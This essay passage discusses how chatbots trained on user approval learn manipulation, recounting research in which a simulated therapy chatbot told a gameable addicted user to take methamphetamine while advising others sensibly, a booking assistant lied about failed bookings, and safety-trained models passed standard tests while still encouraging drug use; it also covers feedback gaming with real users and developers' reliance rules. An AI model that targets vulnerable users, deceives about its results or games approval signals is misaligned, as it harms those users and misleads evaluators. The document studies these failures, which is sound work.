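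In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning they approved of answers that encouraged them to give in. The others approved of answers that were kind but set limits. In a talk called *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) describes a user named Pedro, who is addicted to methamphetamine and worried about losing his job if he can't stay alert. Pedro asks whether to take a small dose to get through the week, and the trained model tells him that he needs it.

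The model learned to do this even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, and it still gave the other 98 per cent sensible advice, because treating the groups differently earned the most approval. If approval scores 1 and disapproval −1, encouraging everyone would average −0.96 and discouraging everyone would average 0.96, while encouraging the 2 per cent and discouraging the rest would average 1. The model could tell the groups apart because the notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues found the same result when the notes did not mention gullibility.

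These results undermine the assumption that ratings are more reflective than choices. Pedro gives his thumbs-up while he is tempted, prompted by the same craving that makes him want the drug. He could disown the craving and still reward the chatbot for indulging it. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, his λ_F would be no higher than his λ_C, and comparing his ratings with his choices would not reveal that he disowns the craving.

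However, the users were all played by another language model, which was told what to approve of, so the experiment didn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their drug use. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority plausibly would, and that this would be enough for a chatbot to learn the behaviour. They also saw harmful behaviour increase in other models, the largest about three times the size of the first.

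The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when three-quarters of the data was safety data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in a different test, where a booking assistant had learned to lie about failed bookings, the assistant trained with this filter learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models, and the models with extra safety training sometimes scored better than before while still encouraging drug use.

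Developers have since reported milder versions of the problem with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love Reactions". People had often given these to friendly goodbyes, so the chatbot began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!". Under the strongest version of the training, the share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a public chatbot, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, and rarely reward a clarifying question. The developers decided not to train directly on these signals and use them only to help rank candidate answers.

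Neither report concerns addiction, so the evidence that approval training would encourage drug use still comes from simulations. But both reports confirm that a chatbot trained on real people's approval can learn what triggers approval instead of what helps. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour at different times, rather than a single reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise the exploitation. This would help someone like Pedro only if the predicted behaviours included something he did after the craving had passed.

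### Developers' rules on reliance

Some developers have also written rules about how much users should depend on their chatbots. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells its Claude models not to optimise for engagement or reliance. Its test for acceptable reliance is largely whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to Frankfurt's idea of endorsement. Someone who asks for working code, for instance, may not want to learn programming. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2025, tells the company's models to avoid behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on them.

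The endorsement test handles some cases well. If Mara opens a chatbot at nine every evening because it helps her wait out the craving, she relies on it heavily and would probably be glad of it in the morning. If she opens it to hear that one more cigarette won't matter, she probably wouldn't be glad of it. She could visit just as often and even give the same thumbs-up in both cases, so the chatbot has to judge from what she says.

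Neither document measures whether users later endorse their reliance. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that average scores on general tests would be poor evidence of this, because their model behaved well with nearly everyone. A developer would learn more by testing the chatbot on people like Pedro, who reward it for the wrong answer, and by asking real users some days later whether they were glad of the help.
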